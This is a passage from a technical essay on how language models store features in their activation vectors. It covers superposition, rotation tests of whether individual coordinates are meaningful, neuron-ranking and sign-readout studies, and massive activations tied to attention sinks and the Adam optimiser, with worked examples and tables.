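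Rotation would mix features even if there were only 200. Superposition also mixes them, because when there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a very small network that has nothing to do with language. It receives a list *x* of feature strengths, squeezes the list into a shorter vector *h*, and tries to rebuild the list:

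h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of W is the direction for feature *i*. Multiplying *h* by Wᵀ projects it onto every feature's direction, and *b* adds a learned offset for each feature. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

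With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity:

| Sparsity | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, at any sparsity.

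Shi and colleagues work through a case of two features in one dimension that shows why sparsity matters. The features have opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂, and each feature is either 0 or 1. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right if only one feature is active, but if both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and both readings are wrong.

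Suppose each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then active 1% of the time, and the expected squared error is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Storing only the first feature and always reading the second as 0 would give an error of 0.1. If each feature is active with probability p, the two errors are 2p² and p, so sharing gives the smaller error whenever p is below one half. The non-linear function is essential because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

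The stream itself has no ReLU, but the MLP neurons that read from it apply a non-linear function and can do the same job.

### What interference costs

In the toy network, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A negative offset can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the readings of active features too.

Suppose that a model with 4,096 dimensions has 100,000 features in random directions, with 200 active, and reads each one by projection. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would detect about 198 of the 200 active features but also report about 1,200 inactive ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would reduce the false reports to about 15, but the model would miss about 36 active features. A ratio of 4.5 is therefore good enough to check whether one common feature is active, but not to list every active feature out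 of 100,000.

Some combinations of features produce the same activation vector, so no readout can tell them apart. For example, if three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and all three features are equally active, they add up to zero, which is also the vector for no active features. As superposition formed in the toy network, the network also became more than three times as vulnerable to small input changes chosen to cause errors.

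Elhage and colleagues say it's very unclear what generalises from their toy network to real ones, and researchers still disagree about how much superposition MLP neurons contain. The embedding table offers suggestive evidence of superposition in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 128,000 rows in 4,096 dimensions, so the rows can't all be orthogonal, and they are used extremely sparsely, with only one active per token. But this doesn't prove that features outnumber dimensions, since the rows could be combinations of fewer shared features, such as "plural" and "animate".

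### Telling the two reasons apart

Rotation and superposition look identical from a single coordinate. The table gives the ratio of signal to interference for one of 200 active features.

| Arrangement of the features | Most features possible | Ratio in one coordinate | Ratio on the feature's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per axis | 4,096 | No interference in its own coordinate | No interference |
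| At right angles, then randomly rotated | 4,096 | 0.07 | No interference |
| Random overlapping directions | No fixed limit | 0.07 | 4.5 |

A coordinate that responds to many unrelated features is therefore not evidence of superposition. Under the definition Shi and colleagues use, superposition requires the feature directions themselves to overlap, and rotation doesn't change the angles between them. Choosing better perpendicular axes can undo a rotation, but it can't remove the overlap between feature directions.

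### Real features are not random

All the ratios above are for independent features with random directions, but in real text, features occur in groups. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

In the toy network, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, and they could not interfere at the same time because they were never both present.

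In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December". An active "December" therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", which is usually helpful. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which most language models also use in training.

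*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls overlap between related concepts "structural interference". Guha found something similar in language models' embedding tables, where many of the largest cosine similarities were between variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

If 20 of the other active features each have a cosine of +0.1 with "Christmas", they add 2 to its projection, twice what "Christmas" itself would add. Twenty random features together would typically add or subtract only 0.07. A high projection may then mean only that the text is about winter holidays, so the ratio of 4.5 overstates how well the projection distinguishes related concepts.

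A single coordinate may be more informative about a theme that several concepts share than about any one concept. If 20 active features all have cosines of 0.1 with one another, the part they share acts like one feature of strength 6.3. If these 20 are among 200 active features, the ratio in a typical coordinate rises from 0.07 for one feature to about 0.45 for the shared part.

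## How much a single coordinate reveals

If feature directions had no relation to the axes, a model's own ("native") coordinates would be no more informative than coordinates along randomly rotated axes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. Native coordinates were more informative than rotated ones on every kind of test, but the advantage was small, and well-chosen directions were far more informative than either.

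### The rotation test

The test measures how well single coordinates match a set of targets. A target can be a linguistic property, a coordinate of another model, or the response of one voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) in a person reading the same sentences. There are four steps:

1. **Match.** For each target, find the coordinate that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively, on one part of the data.
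2. **Score.** Measure the correlation between the same pairs on data held back from step 1, and average over the targets.
3. **Rotate.** Rotate the vectors at random and repeat steps 1 and 2 with the new coordinates. Average the scores from ten rotations.
4. **Optimise.** Search for the rotation that gives the highest score, and measure that score on held-back data too.

In symbols:

score = (1/T) Σ sⱼ · corr(x_m(j), yⱼ)

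Here yⱼ is one of the T targets, x_m(j) is the coordinate matched to it, and sⱼ is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their correlation in step 1. Picking the best of hundreds of coordinates will produce some good matches by luck, but the same is true of the rotated coordinates. A rotation preserves all the distances between vectors, so any drop in the score after rotation must come from the change of axes.

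In an earlier example, coordinate 1 was 1 for animate nouns and coordinate 2 was 1 for plural nouns. Across "ball", "dog", "balls" and "dogs", coordinate 2 has a correlation of 1 with plurality. After a 45-degree rotation, neither coordinate has a correlation above 0.71, and the best further rotation would bring the highest correlation back to 1. If the features in a real model lined up with its axes like this, a random rotation would sharply lower the highest correlation, and no other rotation could improve on the original axes.

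De Varda and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba (a state-space model) and two of Llama 3.2, plus one model each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia families. These models have 124 million to 3 billion parameters and widths from 768 to 3,072, so all are narrower than Llama 3.1 8B.

### A small advantage

The comparison between models used 627 sentences and paired Pythia-160M with each of the other models, and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after random rotation, and it was higher with native axes in all 12 pairs. At these correlations, a coordinate accounts for about 7% and 6% of the variance in its match, respectively. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

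The table shows the results for linguistic properties. The native advantage is the native correlation minus the rotated one, averaged over the models.

| Property | Native advantage | Models with an advantage | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology: does an invented word have the right ending? | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax: is the sentence grammatical? | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
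| Hypernymy: "caterpillars, and other insects" or "gems"? | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings: is the thing seen, heard, tasted? | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Affective ratings: is the word pleasant, exciting? | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

Suppose the best rotated coordinate had a correlation of 0.30 (an invented figure) with a yes-or-no property, half the examples were "yes", and the values within each group were normally distributed. The best cut-off would classify 62% of examples correctly. A native coordinate with a correlation 0.038 higher would reach 64%, while a direction with a correlation of 0.68 would reach 82%.

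None of these tests covers whether a noun is plural or animate. The syntax tests come from BLiMP, and their target is whether a whole sentence is acceptable. The average advantage was positive for all 12 grammatical contrasts tested and statistically significant for eight. It tended to be larger for agreement and irregular word forms than for contrasts that depend only on sentence structure.

### What the best rotation represents

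For the brain data, using every voxel in the language areas, de Varda and colleagues report correlations of 0.037 for randomly rotated axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation in one reading experiment. The other experiment gave 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. In both, the native axes scored about a third of the way from random to best. All these correlations are low partly because a single voxel's response varies so much from one reading of a sentence to the next. The researchers describe the gap between the native axes and the best rotation as larger for linguistic properties and for other models than for the brain.

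For a single property, the best rotation points one axis along the most informative direction. The coordinate on that axis then scores close to what a linear probe could achieve.

Each property could need a different rotation, whereas the native axes have to serve all of them. The researchers therefore searched for one rotation to serve all 16 tasks, and its scores were within 0.015 of those from separate rotations. But those tasks include only 23 targets, counting each rating scale separately, and even the narrowest model has 768 axes, so the result doesn't show that one rotation could give thousands of features an axis each.

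According to de Varda and colleagues, earlier work with the same test found that the native axes of vision networks come much closer to the best rotation. They speculate that language may need the same vector to serve more purposes at once.

### Averages over tokens and layers

The researchers represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors. They left out the first token and any final punctuation, because those vectors were often orders of magnitude longer than the rest. For the word ratings, they averaged only over the tokens of the rated word.

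Averaging over a sentence can hide a property that a coordinate encodes at just one word, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. It can also make a theme that runs through the whole sentence easier to detect. The native advantage at a single token could therefore be larger or smaller than the figures above.

The main results are also averages over layers. At four separate depths, the native advantage was:

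| Property | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.084 |
| Syntax | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Hypernymy | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.023 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.042 |
| Affective ratings | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.046 | 0.033 |

All 20 values are positive and 16 are statistically significant, so the advantage already exists a quarter of the way through the models. The values follow no common trend with depth; morphology's is largest at the last layer and hypernymy's at the earliest depth shown.

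### Sparse readouts

De Varda and colleagues also looked at how evenly a probe spreads its weights over the coordinates. They trained a ridge regression for each property, after rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, and calculated the kurtosis of the weights:

kurtosis = mean of (w − w̄)⁴ / [mean of (w − w̄)²]² − 3

Because of the fourth power, a few large weights raise the kurtosis a great deal. These examples each have 1,000 weights, with positive and negative ones in balance:

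| Weights | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| All of size 1 | −2 |
| Normally distributed | 0 |
| 990 of size 1 and 10 of size 10 | 22.5 |

A random rotation turns each weight into a mixture of all the original weights, which tends to make the weights normally distributed and their kurtosis close to 0. In all 12 models, the kurtosis in the native coordinates was above the range for random rotations, both for the yes-or-no properties and for the ratings.

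This is good evidence that information about these properties is unevenly distributed over the native coordinates, but it doesn't show that a few coordinates are enough to predict them. In the last example, ten coordinates have half of the squared weight and the other 990 have the other half. The researchers fitted the regression separately from the model, so its weights don't show which coordinates the model's later layers rely on. De Varda and colleagues suggest that concentrating information in fewer coordinates could reduce interference between features, but acknowledge that they did not test this.

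### Growth during training

To find out when the native advantage appears, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training. The models in each pair differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. The pairs covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end of training it was 0.014, and it had grown in all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens of text, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. It therefore comes mostly from training rather than the architecture. A later section covers one suspected cause, the optimiser, which is the algorithm that updates the weights.

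In the four larger sizes, the match between the two models' coordinates rose early in training, dropped, and then partly recovered, while the gap between native and rotated axes slowly widened.

### Ranking coordinates by usefulness

Earlier studies examined which coordinates matter for a given property and how many a probe needs. They usually call the coordinates "neurons".

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe and ranked the coordinates by the size of their weights in the probe. The information was spread over many coordinates, with more of it in the top-ranked ones. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that the spread depends on the property, with verbs involving many coordinates and interjections fewer. Coordinates that specialised in word-level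 information were more common in lower layers, while those that specialised in syntax were more common in higher layers.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) used a different probe, which treats each coordinate's values as normally distributed. They started with the most informative coordinate and repeatedly added whichever one helped the probe most. The probe needed only a few coordinates to identify most of the grammatical properties they tested.

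A small number is less surprising than it sounds. Even a random direction has some weights that are much larger than others, so a probe can do quite well with only the top-ranked coordinates. Under the assumptions of the previous section, where a feature has a random direction and interference is equally strong in every coordinate, keeping only the coordinates with the largest weights would have this effect in a model with a width of 768:

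| Coordinates kept | Share of the squared weight | Signal-to-interference ratio, compared with using all 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23% | 48% |
| 100 | 51% | 72% |
| 150 | 64% | 80% |

The ratio falls more slowly than the share because dropping a coordinate also removes its interference. In a model 4,096 wide with 200 active features, the best 100 coordinates would give a ratio of about 1.9, compared with 4.5 for the whole direction. If the feature were active half the time, those 100 coordinates could classify about 82% of cases correctly. To show that a property is unusually concentrated, a study has to compare the native coordinates with rotated ones, as the kurtosis test does.

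### Readable coordinates and used coordinates

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the ranking studies on two grounds. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, whose activation vectors have 768 coordinates, and looked at layers 2, 7 and 12. Their data covered 13 grammatical properties, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages.

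Their first criticism is that the usual evaluation uses the same probe to rank the coordinates and to test the ranking. When they paired probes with rankings from other methods, the probe from Torroba Hennigen and colleagues sometimes did better with random coordinates, or even with its lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its highest-ranked ones. The first probe also had lower selectivity, so some of its success came from memorising words. High accuracy with a few coordinates may therefore be due more to the probe than to the coordinates.

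The other criticism is that a probe may read a property from coordinates the model doesn't use. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked coordinates and observed which word BERT predicted. They compared the two existing rankings with a simpler one of their own, which needs no probe. It ranks each coordinate by how much its average value differs between, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

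In most cases, about 400 of BERT's 768 coordinates at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, could be set to zero without causing more errors. BERT could see the word it was predicting, which made the task easy, so this doesn't show that half the coordinates are unnecessary in general.

Shifting the coordinates towards the average for another label worked much better. For each of the top-ranked coordinates, the new value was:

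new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ (average for the new label − average for the old label)

The multiplier αᵢ was 8 for the top coordinate and smaller for lower-ranked ones. A change counted as successful if BERT predicted the same word in another form, such as "made" for "makes". The table gives the results for English tense once changing more coordinates stopped helping.

| Ranking method | Coordinates changed (layers 2, 7, 12) | Successful changes |
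|---|---|---|
| Weights of a linear probe | 60, 50, 60 | 39%, 37%, 51% |
| Adding the most helpful coordinate each time | 150, 70, 120 | 26%, 34%, 41% |
| Difference of averages | 30, 30, 30 | 38%, 34%, 46% |

The methods also needed 30 to 150 coordinates for Spanish number and gender. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the 50 coordinates whose averages differed most produced the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while setting them to zero never did.

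The difference-of-averages ranking was usually the least accurate of the three for probing, but the most effective for changing BERT's output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can read and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same. This agrees with the removal experiments on whole directions, but this comparison of rankings favours their own. The shift is a multiple of the difference between averages, and their ranking selects the coordinates where that difference is largest. For the same number of coordinates, it therefore tends to push the vector further than the other rankings do.

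They also found that some coordinates matter for the same property in several languages. At layer 7, the top 100 coordinates for number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, whereas two random selections would share about 13. This is good evidence that the model uses a similar direction for number in both languages. But the overlap would probably remain if we rotated the axes, because two similar directions have their largest weights on mostly the same coordinates in any set of axes.

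### Reading only the signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a much stronger claim for single coordinates in *The Signs Were Always There*. They propose that each coordinate works like a switch, with its sign carrying the content and its size the strength, so reading a concept doesn't require learning a direction. They call this approach Bag of Dims. They study four language models, including Mistral 7B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates.

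They ran every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, after the marker that starts a text, and recorded whether each coordinate was positive or negative. They then scored each coordinate on 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions:

score = (1 + |p_in − p_out|) / 2

Here p_in is the share of the concept's tokens for which the coordinate is positive, and p_out is the share for the rest of the vocabulary. A useless coordinate scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If a coordinate were positive for 80% of animal words and 10% of other tokens, it would score 0.85.

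In Mistral 7B, the best coordinate for each concept had an average score between 0.85 and 0.88 at every reported depth, from the first layer to the last. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best coordinate rarely scored above 0.65.

A score of 0.85 is much better than the 55% calculated in the previous section for the best coordinate when 200 unrelated features are active. However, this task is easier because each token appears alone, without a sentence to add other features. The tokens for a concept also tend to be whole English words, while the full vocabulary includes word fragments, pieces of code and other languages. A coordinate that responded to common English words could therefore score well on many concepts, and comparing against random sets of tokens doesn't control for this.

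The token sets may be smaller than the main results suggest. The paper gives 50 tokens per concept for those results, but in a comparison using Gemma, a median of only 11 per concept are single tokens for the model. With 11 tokens, about four of Mistral's 4,096 coordinates would have the same sign for all of them by chance, and each would score about 0.75. If the main results use sets this small, the chance level is much higher than 0.65, though still below the reported scores.

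### The untrained-model control

Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the procedure on models with random weights. The table shows the average score of the best coordinate.

| Model | Width | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The trained scores here are lower than in the main results. They are close to those Nalagatla reported in *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work that ran the tokens without the starting marker. In Gemma, leaving out the marker reduced the number of concepts with a coordinate scoring at least 0.75 from 175 to 137.

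The control is convincing evidence that the signs reflect something the models learned. But training creates directions for concepts, and a direction affects the signs of individual coordinates even if it has no relation to the axes. To show that the native coordinates are special, the researchers would have to rotate the trained model's vectors and score the new coordinates in the same way. Neither version reports such a test. Based on de Varda and colleagues' results, I expect rotated coordinates would score only slightly lower.

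The same problem affects the most striking result, on next-token prediction. When Nalagatla and colleagues replaced every coordinate of the final vector with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign, the four models kept between 56% and 94% of their original top-five accuracy. Shuffling the signs reduced it to zero. But in any set of axes where a vector's coordinates are roughly normally distributed around zero, replacing them with their signs gives a vector that has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the original. Keeping the signs therefore preserves most of the vector's direction, which shuffling them destroys.

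### Many coordinates at once

To detect a concept reliably, Nalagatla and colleagues take all the coordinates that score at least 0.75 and count how many have the expected sign. In Mistral 7B, this count separates a concept's tokens from the rest almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.998. (AUC is the chance that a random token from the concept ranks above a random token from outside it.) The method needs no training beyond choosing the coordinates, but the count is still a weighted sum over many coordinates, with weights of +1, −1 and 0, so in that sense the method also uses a direction.

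The coordinates that make up a concept's pattern also change with depth. In the earlier version, Nalagatla found that the sets of coordinates for the same concept at non-neighbouring layers overlapped about as much as expected by chance. In running text, only about 58% of coordinates kept the sign they had when the token was by itself. A catalogue of what each coordinate means would therefore have to be made separately for each layer, and would often be wrong about individual coordinates in real sentences.

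Nalagatla and colleagues also tested whether the signs affect what the model predicts. They flipped the signs in a concept's pattern while the model was running, without changing the sizes of the values. In Mistral 7B, this lowered the scores of number words by 7.2 logits, compared with 2.3 for flipping equally many random coordinates. For animal words, the drop was only 1.9, compared with 1.2 for random flips. Flipping one coordinate or a small group had no effect until they flipped more than about 200 to 500 together.

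## Coordinates with unusually large values

In most language models, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The largest values are nearly the same whatever the text is about, so they carry almost no information about individual words. But they badly distort some common measurements of activation vectors.

### Large on many tokens or huge on a few

Some coordinates are fairly large on many tokens, while a massive activation is a single enormous value in one token's vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median at that layer.

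| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short text, Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 values at each layer, of which at most four are massive. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

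Sun and colleagues also searched the two Llama models for coordinates that are large on many tokens. To qualify, a coordinate had to exceed 6 on more than 6% of tokens in more than a quarter of the layers, in nearly every text. They found 10 such coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them had massive activations.

Massive activations start in an early MLP. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), unusually large weights in that MLP drive a few neurons to extreme activations, and other large weights turn these into huge values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens for a given token. Unlike most coordinates, this one has an identifiable function, but that function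 is to trigger massive activations, not to represent a concept.

### What the huge values do

When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting equally many ordinary values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts changed almost nothing, so the model's performance depends on these values being present, but little on how they vary.

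Language models seem to use massive activations mainly in attention. A token's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. From layer 3 of Llama 2 7B onward, most of the weight goes to the tokens with massive activations, a pattern known as an attention sink.

Normalisation helps make these tokens a neutral target for attention. Suppose the first token's vector has coordinates of 2,600 and −1,500, and the others are around 0.2. The vector's root mean square is about 47, and dividing by it gives 55, −32 and values around 0.004, so little remains to distinguish one first word from another. Attention then brings in nearly the same information from this token in every text.

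When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned target in each attention head, the massive activations disappeared and the model predicted text equally well. Letting the attention weights add up to less than 1 did not get rid of them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that this change does remove the attention sink, so the need for somewhere to put unused attention can't be the whole explanation.

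*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examines another possible benefit, which applies only during training. The first token receives gradients (the signals used to update the model's weights) from every later token that attends to it. Normalisation divides those gradients by the size of the token's vector, so a very long vector limits the gradient that accumulates at the first token. In a model with 51 million parameters, this effect depended on the size of the whole vector. Removing the largest coordinate reduced that size by only about 5%, because other coordinates were also large.

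### How one coordinate distorts a measurement

Suppose two vectors each have one coordinate of 100 and 4,095 coordinates that are either +1 or −1. If the signs in the two vectors are unrelated, the products of the small coordinates roughly cancel:

- dot product: 100 × 100 + about 0 = 10,000
- squared length of each vector: 10,000 + 4,095 = 14,095
- cosine similarity: 10,000 / 14,095 ≈ 0.71

Without the large coordinate, the similarity would be about 0. If the vectors instead agreed on three-quarters of their signs, as the vectors for two related words might, the similarity would be 0.50 without the large coordinate and 0.85 with it. The large coordinate makes unrelated words look similar and shrinks the gap between related and unrelated ones.

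Principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector, so a coordinate that is always 100 has no effect. But a coordinate that is +100 for half of the tokens and −100 for the other half has a variance of 10,000. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a variance of 1 each, the first principal component lies along this one coordinate and accounts for 71% of the variance, even if the others contain all the information about the words.

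Real models can be more extreme than this example. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT and two other models, all 768 coordinates wide. In two late layers of one of them, XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. They also removed the most influential coordinates and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones could explain:

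| Model and layer | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last layer | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| XLNet, last layer | 3% | 2% |

When Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in the last four layers, the coordinates that dominated similarity often affected the models' predictions less than others did. The dominant coordinates were strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation. This result is compatible with the collapse of Llama 2 7B, because Sun and colleagues removed massive activations near the start of the model, so nearly all the later layers ran without them.

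The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example with a constant 100, subtracting the average alone restores the similarities of about 0 and 0.50. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the vectors, cosine similarity matched people's judgments of word similarity more closely, and the apparent loss of quality in later layers disappeared. Researchers can also compare ranks instead of raw values, or leave out the affected tokens, as de Varda and colleagues did with the first token and final punctuation in their rotation test.

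### The apparent collapse in the middle layers

Li and Subramani counted how many principal components they needed to account for 90% of the variance in the vectors of English words. In some models, the number fell to one in the middle layer.

| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
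| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

Nearly all the variance among the vectors in the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B lies along one direction. But probes could still identify a word's inflection from these vectors 97% of the time, so most of the information about words must lie in the small remaining variance.

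Li and Subramani link the collapse to unusually large values. The largest they recorded was about 8,000, in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Values in Llama 3 8B peaked at 30 to 40, in its final layers. A value of 8,000 can produce the collapse even if it is rare. Suppose one recorded word in twenty has that value in one particular coordinate, the other words have 0 there, and the remaining 1,535 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 10. The first principal component would then account for 95% of the variance.

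Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B too. Li and Subramani recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so they never measured the special marker that normally comes first in Llama's input. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't normally add such a marker, so the first token can be an ordinary word and end up in the sample. This probably explains part of the contrast between Llama and the models that collapse, although Li and Subramani did not test it.

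A study that includes the first token does find a collapse in Llama. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, stacked the vectors of all the tokens in a text into one matrix. They proved a lower bound on how much of the matrix's total squared length lies along its most important direction:

share ≥ M / (M + R)

Here M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The full bound is slightly higher if the other vectors partly align with the first. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, the share is at least 10,000 / 10,099, or 99%.

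The researchers then removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, the attention sink never formed, and most of the collapse disappeared. This is convincing evidence that massive activations cause the collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also argue that the middle layers compress information, keeping the high-level context and discarding what is redundant. The bound doesn't support this claim, because it holds no matter how much the other 99 vectors vary.

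### Why the large values line up with the axes

In a model 4,096 wide, a vector of length 2,600 in a random direction would have coordinates with a typical magnitude of about 41, or 1/64 of its length. The concentration of so much of the length in one or two coordinates therefore needs explaining.

Elhage and colleagues studied this in their 2023 rotation experiments, using a model whose activation vectors have 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had values above 6 for at least some tokens. As a more general test, they calculated the kurtosis of each activation vector's coordinates. On the scale used earlier, the kurtosis was far above 0 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 0 after a random rotation.

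They first suspected normalisation, but the large values remained when all coordinates shared a single normalisation weight. They then suspected the limited precision with which computers store numbers. To test this, they trained models that rotate the vector every time a layer reads from the stream or writes to it, so that the layers compute in different axes from the ones used to store the stream's values.

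| Training run | Kurtosis in the stream's axes | Kurtosis in the axes where layers compute |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 0 | The same axes |
| One rotation, shared by all layers | About 0 | Far above 0 |
| A different rotation for each read and write | About 0 | Slightly above 0 |

All three models learned equally well, so a transformer does not need large values on single coordinates. The large values appeared along the axes in which the layers compute, and became prominent only when all the layers shared those axes. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence against the precision hypothesis. Of the remaining explanations, they most suspected the optimiser, Adam, but they did not claim to have proved it.

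Adam keeps separate statistics for every weight:

step = −(learning rate) × (running average of gradient) / √(running average of gradient²)

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent would change the first weight 100 times as much as the second, but Adam changes both by the same amount because it divides each gradient by its own typical size. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradients become about 7.0 and 7.1, and Adam again takes equal steps, now along the new axes. In the original coordinates, those steps change only the first weight. The choice of axes therefore affects what Adam learns, but it doesn't change the step gradient descent takes.

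*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that randomly rotating all of GPT-2's parameters together slowed training with Adam by 16%. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) finds that, in a simple model made of two matrices, gradient descent and the newer Muon and Shampoo make equivalent updates after this kind of rotation, while Adam and RMSProp do not.

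Researchers tested the optimiser's effect directly by training two copies of a 12-million-parameter model on a collection of simple children's stories, one with Adam and the other using gradient descent with momentum. The kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though the second copy was trained until it predicted text as well as the first, which took about 16 times as many steps. *S2D* (2026) cites this contrast as evidence that extreme values are mostly a side effect of the optimiser.

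That test used a tiny model, but there is also evidence from a much larger one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 2025 study in which Park and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. They replaced Adam with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring particular axes, and the usual outliers did not appear.

The architecture also affects how large these values become. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models trained with Adam had much smaller activations after changes to the architecture gave them another way to rescale their vectors. The findings are compatible if the architecture makes it useful for some vectors to be very long, and Adam helps to concentrate that length in a few coordinates. Kurtosis measures only the concentration, so a model trained with gradient descent could have a very long first-token vector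 and still have a kurtosis near 0.

Which coordinates become large depends partly on the random seed used in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the version followed through training, the largest coordinates were settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. How large the values get also depends on weight decay. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the setting would roughly halve the peak.

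Adam's dependence on the axes might also explain why features are slightly easier to read in native coordinates than in rotated ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Large weights on the same coordinates

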